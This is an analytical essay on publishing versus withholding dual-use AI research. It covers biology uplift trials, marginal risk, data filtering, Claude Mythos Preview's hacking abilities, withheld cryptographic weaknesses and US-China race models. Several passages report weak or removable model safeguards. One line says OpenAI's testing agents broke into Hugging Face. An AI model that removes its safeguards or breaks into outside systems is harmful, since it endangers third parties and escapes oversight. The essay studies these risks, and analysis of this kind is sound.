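AI helps beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, while those without it answered about 5% correctly. The paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability.

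The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so safeguards on commercial chatbots were a weak barrier in this study.

AI gave no advantage on one set of problems, where both groups had received the published paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants only had to read the right literature instead of searching for it. The result is tentative, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits the direct chain, because a detailed paper can sometimes help a beginner as much as a chatbot does.

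The study was itself an information hazard, since would-be attackers could learn from it that AI can substitute for expertise. Zhang and colleagues left out operational details but published it because they reasoned that governments and developers could not prepare for a danger they did not know about.

People with some training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, even though they are probably closer to being able to carry out an attack. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thinks present chatbots have a relatively limited effect on the danger but expects that models built for biological research could change this. Given the trials, his assessment of chatbots seems fair for novices in 2025, but there is too little evidence to judge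 the danger from a graduate student using a 2026 model.

### The marginal-risk objection

Openness advocates point out that a dangerous answer from an AI model adds no risk if the same answer is on the first page of search results. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case and asked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most had not made this comparison. In one 2023 study of biological weapons, for instance, participants used an open-weight model without its safeguards, but no control group had only the internet.

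The objection was sound at the time. In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each ran a study in which participants planned mock biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

Later studies include the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues asked for. They found that 2025 models added a lot of help with problems on a screen, but the added help in a laboratory was uncertain. Open-weight models, which people can download, have also improved a great deal. Reflection tested 13 of them on practical questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, with Beam the highest, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. On a separate test of dangerous biology requests, ten of the 13 refused 36% or fewer, even before anyone had tried to remove their safeguards.

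Developers now use marginal risk to decide whether to release a model, but they measure it against different baselines. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from Switzerland, describes a test in which the developers removed the safeguards and asked for instructions for weapons that someone might make at home. It concludes that the answers were insufficient to make such weapons and contained nothing that was not already on the web. The developers left out biological weapons because making them takes specialised equipment.

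Reflection compared Beam mainly with other open-weight models. In one experiment, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help and that Beam adds no significant risk to what is already available.

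That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment had no group with only internet access, so it cannot show how much either model helped. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. This may have been luck or unusual ability, but an attack takes only one capable person, so the best results matter more than the median.

Comparing each model with the last one also lets small increases in danger add up. Ten releases could each pass because they add only a little to what people can already download, and together give the public far more dangerous tools than anyone would have approved in one step. Reflection can fairly reply that withholding Beam would protect nobody while anyone can download Kimi K3 for free. Both points are right, which is a reason to judge a release against a fixed limit as well as against its competitors.

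### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Ordinary safeguards train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Filtering the data leaves less for an attacker to recover.

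O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that had been automatically filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

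Anthropic found a smaller effect in a 2025 experiment. Filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge, without noticeably harming its other abilities.

Filtering has two important limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were about one-seventieth the size of Beam, and a much larger model may work out some of what it has not read. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when a user supplied it, so an AI agent that can search the web may look up a paper that was filtered out of its training data. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore works best if the most dangerous biological papers and datasets are also hard to find, which is one of the better arguments for withholding them.

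Few developers appear to filter this thoroughly. Reflection removed personal data, sexual content and some other harmful material from Beam's training data, but deferred filters for specific dangers until future models. The lack of those filters may partly explain why Beam did so well on the pathogen test.

### Withholding GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have twice made headlines by calling a language model too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 and a paper about the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one in November.

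The feared harms did not appear. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delayed release cannot have been the main reason, because two young computer scientists from Brown University had published a copy of GPT-2 in August, after training it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The harms did not appear after OpenAI released the original either. GPT-2's text was probably too clumsy to save a propagandist much work. Machine-written spam did become common later, with much better models.

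Anthropic had stronger evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes how Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before others learned of the flaws. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use.

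Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. But the institute could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is an outside review of all the public evidence that treats finding a flaw separately from exploiting one. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because the testers used an earlier version of Mythos.

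It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but the organisations were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms after the maintainers had checked the code with other AI tools. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

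The restriction may not have kept this level of ability exclusive for long. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), outside tests by mid-May suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Anthropic's model at finding flaws and writing attacks, though early users found that both models still needed skilled people to direct them. Sceptics noted that the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the worst predictions, but on Epoch AI's figures GPT-5.5 was weaker than the model Anthropic held back.

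GPT-2 is therefore a poor precedent for dismissing the caution over Mythos. OpenAI was guessing how people would use GPT-2, and there was no flaw that anyone could repair during the nine months, although the company did build a tool to detect the model's text. Outsiders confirmed much of Mythos's ability, and companies used the time to fix their software, though nobody can say how many attacks this prevented.

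In both cases the company restricted a model. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in its paper, and Anthropic was controlling who could use Mythos. Both companies acted at the end of the indirect chain, when it is much easier to see what a model can do than a year or two earlier, when somebody publishes a training method.

### Whether defenders need the same tools

Openness advocates object that restricting a model also keeps it from most of the people who have to defend themselves against attacks. Mythos is clearly useful to defenders. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Anthony Grieco of Cisco, which makes network equipment, told Reuters that Mythos scans large amounts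 of code much faster and helps experts reduce false alarms. Hospitals and small software projects need this help at least as much as Microsoft does, but they did not get it in April.

The usual reply is that patching takes time, and Epoch AI's findings strengthen it. If Mythos improved most clearly at exploiting known flaws, it would be especially useful against systems whose owners had not installed an available patch. The same skill helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. But Epoch AI expects wide access to such models to lead to many more successful attacks unless organisations patch much faster. For software, this adds to the case for the head start that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' model.

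A head start does much less against a pathogen, because vaccines take far longer to deploy than software patches. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but regulators didn't authorise one until about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Billions of people waited longer for a dose, and some refused it. AI may speed up vaccine design, but running trials, manufacturing doses and persuading people to take them would still take time.

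Many of the best defences against a pandemic don't require knowing how to cause one. Governments can stock masks, improve ventilation, watch for unusual outbreaks and require companies to screen DNA orders without giving everyone a model that answers dangerous questions. This makes the case for openness weaker in biology than in software.

The restrictions would still hinder biologists. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore run programmes that give vetted users access to advanced capabilities. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab for medical research and protection against biological weapons, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic,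 according to Hindustan Times. Vetted access gives researchers most of the benefit while withholding these capabilities from other users, but it works only as long as no open-weight model has the same capabilities.

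## The encryption weaknesses withheld in December 2026

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the weaknesses they had found in some of the internet's cryptography, a research result rather than a model. People argued publicly about whether the companies had disclosed too little, and the American government reportedly wanted them to pause the research.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks. A related technique, the digital signature, lets a device check that a software update comes from its maker. Many of these protections depend on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used method, is safe only while nobody can quickly split a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem,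 the discrete logarithm. A large enough quantum computer could break both, as Patton and Schwabe explain in *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). Nobody has built one yet, but the American standards agency NIST published replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are infinite grids of regularly spaced points.

### From the lattice papers to the joint statement

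AI had already broken a newer scheme that summer. On 28 July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had attacked HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The model recovered working keys for two test challenges in a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). A separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method. Anthropic had sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June and told NIST's public mailing list when it published the result.

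Anthropic prepared its lattice results in a similar way. It sent drafts to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Ten days later *Nature* asked in a headline whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating about RSA. On Sunday 29 November an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers. Many readers took the link as a hint, but the engineer then said it was not an announcement.

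Anthropic published four papers the next evening, Monday 30 November. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than older methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the review group calculated that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The group expected researchers to improve the attack, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in "unstructured" lattices, which lack the extra regularity that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient.

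On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the cryptography. The NSA separately told operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. The warning came two days after the lattice papers, so many people assumed it was about them, but British officials said it was not. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the withheld discovery as new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

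OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on OpenAI's website on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which the companies said had always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

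Meanwhile, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked the labs to suspend cryptography research. The *Financial Times* reported that the agency wanted to limit such research to small, tightly defined teams in close contact with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) added on 6 December that the two labs, and to a lesser extent Google, had been warning the government since the summer. It said they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

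It is unclear whether the labs complied. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP inferred from the joint statement that the labs were still running encryption tests. The companies say they run such tests before releasing a model. But they also promise stronger safeguards to keep even their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They could be testing what a model can do without developing a complete attack.

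### What "weakness" could mean

As of 6 December, the public did not know which algorithms were affected, whether the two labs had found the same weakness, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. It also did not know how much easier an attack had become, which matters most for judging the danger. Cryptographers often aim for 128-bit security, meaning that the best attack should take about 2^128 steps. If a shortcut reduced the number of steps by a factor of a million, about 2^108 would remain, still far too many for any computer. If it reduced the number by a factor of a billion billion, about 2^68 would remain, which a government could carry out.

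Either shortcut would count as a weakness in the mathematics. The labs' belief that they could get further with more computing power suggests that their line of attack is promising but unfinished, though the account of that belief comes from a single news report.

### Why Anthropic published one result and withheld another

Neither company has publicly explained why the lattice papers were published and the later findings withheld. The most likely reason is that nobody can use the lattice papers to attack anything. Even someone with a large quantum computer would do better with older methods against the keys people use. Cryptographers, however, could use the papers immediately. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group has already asked NIST to standardise schemes based on more varied mathematics,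 even if they are less efficient. The attack on HAWK worked on ordinary hardware, but HAWK was only a candidate, so publishing the attack endangered no deployed system.

The withheld weaknesses concern cryptography that people rely on now. If VandeHei's account is right, a published method could let a well-funded government try to complete the attack before most organisations had replaced their systems. Foreign governments could probably use such a method sooner than they could discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help attackers most in this situation.

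Withholding results has a drawback that the companies indirectly acknowledge. They call testing cryptography "best practice" because people come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. That trust depends on independent experts learning how the attempts went. Outside cryptographers checked the lattice results before publication, but the public can rely only on what the companies and government officials say about the withheld ones.

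### Whether defenders can move in time

Others will probably find the weaknesses before long. Two labs found them separately, Google was reportedly making progress on the same kind of mathematics, and two teams had attacked HAWK using different methods. All this work used models from American companies, so it is only weak evidence of how soon a Chinese lab could do the same.

Defenders can already protect their systems without the withheld details by moving to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. For some systems this is quick. The NSA says many web servers need only new settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, used post-quantum encryption for just over 35% of human traffic in early 2025. By December 2026 the figure was 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA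 Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

Digital signatures take longer to replace, because organisations have to reissue certificates and sign their software again. Owners may have to replace devices that have the signature check built into their hardware. An executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 to protect the key exchange of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures and until 2035 to finish everything, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). Britain also wants large organisations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

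The same period of secrecy therefore helps some defenders much more than others. Suppose the secret lasts a year on average (an invented figure). The formula given earlier for a race between a defence and a leak then gives an organisation that needs about six months to migrate a two-in-three chance of finishing before the leak, and a hospital network that needs five years a one-in-six chance. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish by mid-2027, so they are among those best protected by their own decision to withhold the weaknesses.

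Even an immediate migration would come too late for some data. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted messages and store them until they can read them. Secrecy about the weaknesses may delay that, but nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a foreign government already holds. Philip Reiner of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that data adversaries had already stolen was now on "an even tighter clock" (*NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

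### The demand to name the algorithms

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, demanded that the labs at least name the affected algorithms and say how large the effect is. Defenders could use the names to decide what to replace first. Ethereum and Bitcoin both depend on elliptic curves, and neither network can change until its many independent participants agree. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation has brought forward its target for resisting quantum computers and AI, but only to mid-2028.

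The names also matter to people who have already started to migrate. Many browsers and cloud providers now use hybrids, which combine a post-quantum scheme with a conventional one so that an attacker has to break both. If the withheld weakness made the conventional half useless, the connection's security would depend entirely on lattices, the mathematics in which Anthropic had just lost a little confidence.

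Naming the algorithms might reveal less than it seems to, because outsiders have already narrowed down the possibilities. On 2 December the investor Nic Carter noted that the NSA still recommended lattice-based standards. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports his suggestion that either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. Three days later the companies ruled out any connection with the lattice papers. Foreign cryptographers can follow the same reasoning.

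The labs could reply that confirmation is more useful than a good guess, but how much more depends on the adversary. A government that could run as many agents as OpenAI did on the Millennium Prize problems could attack RSA and elliptic curves at the same time, so knowing which one to attack might save it about half the effort. A group with the resources for only one attempt would benefit more, but is unlikely to find a new attack on either.

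Deciding whether to publish the size of the effect is harder. Publishing a small number would reassure everyone, but publishing a large one would show adversaries that the search is worth funding. If labs published only the small numbers, people would learn to assume that any withheld number was large. The case for naming the algorithms is therefore stronger than the case for giving the size, at least until the most exposed organisations have migrated.

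Other critics accepted that the labs had to keep some details secret but thought the labs had communicated badly. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received the lattice papers in advance, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. Eurasia Review proposes short, dated assessments for such cases, stating what experts have established, who checked it, whether anyone needs to act and when to expect an update. The joint statement of 5 December tells readers what to do, but not who outside government has checked the findings or when the companies will publish more.

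### Two labs, the NSA and China

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. According to Anews, he told CBS on 6 December that the episode showed an urgent need for openness so that defenders could adapt. He also called it "kind of like insane" that two labs could create such a risk for the United States and the world.

His point about defenders is weaker here than for ordinary software flaws. A programmer often needs the details of a flaw to write a patch, whereas an organisation can adopt post-quantum encryption without knowing how the old kind fails. The companies can also say that they did not create the weaknesses, but finding them did change the risk, because two private companies now have knowledge that could become a way to read other people's messages. The government also knows about the weaknesses, which limits the companies' freedom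 but does not let the public check what the companies or the government do.

The labs defend continuing the research by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports looking for weaknesses but does not settle whether to publish them. If adversaries will soon find them anyway, secrecy gives little protection and early warnings become more important.

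Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. The fear is reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have security well below what is needed to stop a determined state. A pause would protect against theft in a way that withholding a paper does not, because no one can steal a discovery from a lab that has not made it. The NSA may have other reasons for wanting secrecy, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Yet it has urged a move to encryption that would make its own eavesdropping harder, which suggests it takes the danger seriously.

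If the labs had stopped work before finding any weaknesses, the government would have had none to warn about in December. If Chinese labs are only months behind, a pause would also have gained little time compared with the years many organisations need to migrate. Restricting the work to small, closely guarded teams, as the NSA reportedly asked, looks like the better option because it makes theft harder while letting the labs find the weaknesses they need to warn people about.

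## Conflict between the United States and China

American officials feared that China might steal the labs' work on encryption. Many people in American AI have the same fear about frontier research in general, and they often run three reasons for it together. Publication may shorten the American lead, which labs could otherwise use to slow down and make their systems safe. It may strengthen China's armed forces and intelligence agencies. And if AI suddenly shifts the balance of power, a government that is falling behind may resort to sabotage or war. These arguments make different assumptions:

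| Concern | Who is ahead | What the leader does with the lead | How the other side reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for safety | The United States, by long enough to finish the safety work | Slows down to make its systems safe | China carries on at full speed |
| A stronger rival military | The United States, or neither side | Builds better weapons and intelligence tools | China puts American findings to military use |
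| Sabotage or war | Either side, by a growing margin | Seeks dominance, or seems to | The government that is behind attacks before it is too late |

The fear of sabotage or war can also be a reason to disclose more, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst.

### Time to slow down for safety

Amodei relied on the argument about time when he called on labs to slow down in September 2026. He wrote that they can slow down only by as much as "the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", above all China, because Chinese projects that have not slowed down would otherwise overtake them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the passage in a critical article from December. In January Amodei had still thought that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according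 to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making sure its systems were safe. He called this a guess and said it might not work. Bostrom had used a similar figure in 2016, in an example where a lab needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling an AI system after finishing the rest of it. If a less careful competitor is only three months behind, the lab cannot do this work without losing its lead.

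Bostrom thinks publishing methods and code makes such close races more likely, because it removes differences that would otherwise keep some developers ahead of others. A close race also rules out safety measures that make a system much slower or less capable. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Amodei wants to preserve the American lead over China with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The same reasoning applies to papers, because if a published training method saves Chinese labs three months, American labs have three months less to work on safety.

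Those months matter only if the lead is about as long as the safety work takes. If the work takes six months, saving three months makes no difference to a lab two years ahead, and a lab one month ahead could not finish the work either way. The best Chinese open-weight models trail closed American ones by a few months, so if Bostrom's figure is right, small changes in the lead could matter now.

The argument also depends on American labs using their lead for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A lead over China also doesn't protect a lab from American competitors. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI could overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation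 that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Without some such agreement, withholding research from China mostly gives American labs more time to race each other.

### Military and intelligence advantage

Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that American military and intelligence leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier. He said China is investing heavily in energy, talent and chips, and lags meaningfully only in chips. If he is right, Chinese labs would benefit most from reading about methods that save computing power. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese companies already rely on better algorithms and engineering to make up for the chips they lack.

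Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and finds a way to get the same results with half as much. If the lab keeps the method secret, its effective advantage grows to twentyfold. If it publishes, both labs benefit equally and the advantage stays at tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods work better at larger scale. Publishing one of those would help the American lab more than the Chinese one.

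It is much less clear how a better model would change the military balance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists some possibilities. A cyberweapon might suddenly destroy a country's power and water systems. AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A country with such abilities could threaten a nuclear-armed country without fearing its response. None of these weapons exists, and the argument rests mostly on the expectation that AI far beyond human ability would speed up all military research at once.

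Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. An army also needs factories, energy, minerals, trained people and allies. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, nobody could assume the United States would still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises American policy as an attempt to deny China advantages that nobody has specified.

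These objections work well against secrecy about general training methods, which are many steps away from a weapon. They are weaker against secrecy about hacking and code-breaking, because a government could use a working attack on encryption immediately, without building anything. The military argument therefore supports withholding particular results, such as the encryption weaknesses of December 2026, more than withholding AI research in general.

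### Sabotage and preventive war

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it could allow the country to impose its will on the others. They therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

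Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. They describe a series of increasingly serious actions, starting with spying. A government could then secretly damage a training run, for example by having an insider tamper with the data, so that the model performed badly. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two superpowers are already in this position, because data centres are hard to defend. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

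The theory has some historical support. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant in a covert attack that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. In the early 1960s, however, the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments may be less willing to sabotage a strong country than a weak one because of the risk of war.

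The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A government threatened with nuclear war has to respond only if missiles are on their way. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a government would have to strike first, based on its judgement of a rival's research. If AI improves steadily, there may be no moment when that research clearly becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce this danger by telling each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres far from cities.

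This theory does not clearly favour secrecy. Publishing methods would narrow the gap between the two countries, giving each less reason to fear the other's sudden dominance. Secrecy could also make a modest project look like a bid for dominance, much as Flerov inferred an American bomb project from the absence of papers on fission. But a paper explaining how to automate AI research could help more governments start projects that others find threatening, and news of a large advance in capability might provoke an attack that secrecy would have avoided.

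Better security involves a similar conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to protect their weights from terrorists, but their form of deterrence works only if governments can find out what rivals are doing. They write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and testers got into Anthropic's Slack in autumn 2026. Closing such routes would protect American labs' lead, but it would also leave Beijing with less evidence that those labs were not close to superintelligence.

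The wish to avoid war also conflicts with the wish for more time to make AI safe. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a large lead over China, which The Decoder reports as 12 to 24 months. In the other, China is close behind, which Anthropic calls destabilising. Hendrycks and colleagues think that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage, which would make the large lead more dangerous than the close race. The two positions differ on how Beijing would react. A large American lead could provide time for safety if China tolerated it, but the United States might be safer with a smaller lead if China would try to destroy a large one.

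### What models of a race predict

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) present a mathematical model of two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with a random capability x between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s.

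The winner uses the technology, with a probability of 1 − s that this causes a disaster harming both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − η if its rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η is enmity, or how much a state hates losing, and at η = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Luck also affects who wins. The chance that state 1 wins is:

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

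The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning regardless of performance. At m = 6, a state ahead by 0.5 in performance wins about 95% of the time. If m is infinite, the better performer always wins. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this case, and Emery-Xu and colleagues extend that model.

If the better performer always wins and both states know that one leads by Δ in capability, the result is simple:

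leader's safety = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

The formula depends on how much safety the state behind would give up. If the leader's safety is s, the state behind can expect (1 − η)s from losing. It will not reduce its safety below that level, because winning would then be worth less to it than losing. The leader can therefore keep its safety ηs above the rival's minimum. Its lead, Δ, offsets this difference, so ηs = Δ.

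If enmity (η) is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If published methods reduce the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. This illustrates Bostrom's argument about openness. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and if η fell to 0.4, the chance of disaster with the smaller lead would be 50%. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race would have less reason to put speed before safety.

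The model also shows what happens when states reveal their capabilities without sharing any methods. With η = 0.8 and capabilities between 0 and 3, working through the formulas gives these average risks when the better performer always wins:

| What the states know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 12% |
| Both capabilities | 24% |

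The most dangerous of the three cases is public information, where the states know each other's capabilities, because states that know they are nearly tied reduce their safety to get ahead. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state can be careful because it will probably win. The danger then comes mainly from races between two weak states, which are rarer than close races. In the safest case, neither state knows whether reducing safety would help it, but labs that test their models constantly are no longer in that position.

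Emery-Xu and colleagues found that luck can change whether public or private information is more dangerous. In the example they plot, public information is more dangerous only when m, which is lower when luck matters more, is above 6. When luck matters more, two states that know they are close in strength gain little by cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. A state that knows it is weak but does not know its rival's strength changes its behaviour more slowly. The models disagree about openness because *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out luck.

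Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when developers know which steps lead to success, as when they are improving an existing technology. That describes much of AI in 2026. If AI systems also speed up their own improvement, a small lead could soon become a large one. Both points suggest that publishing precise comparisons of two nearly equal rivals could be dangerous, but evidence that one is well ahead could make both rivals more careful.

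The Cold War has examples of both effects. In the late 1950s Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed the American programme. In contrast, when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States was close behind and hurried to catch up.

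The risk is higher if the losing state can also cause a disaster, for example by testing an unsafe system, because neither state then gets the full benefit of its own caution. In the simplest version of the model, where nobody knows anyone's capability, and with η = 0.8, states choose a safety level 40% lower if the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's. Assuming that the loser can also cause a disaster probably fits AI better than the basic model does, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

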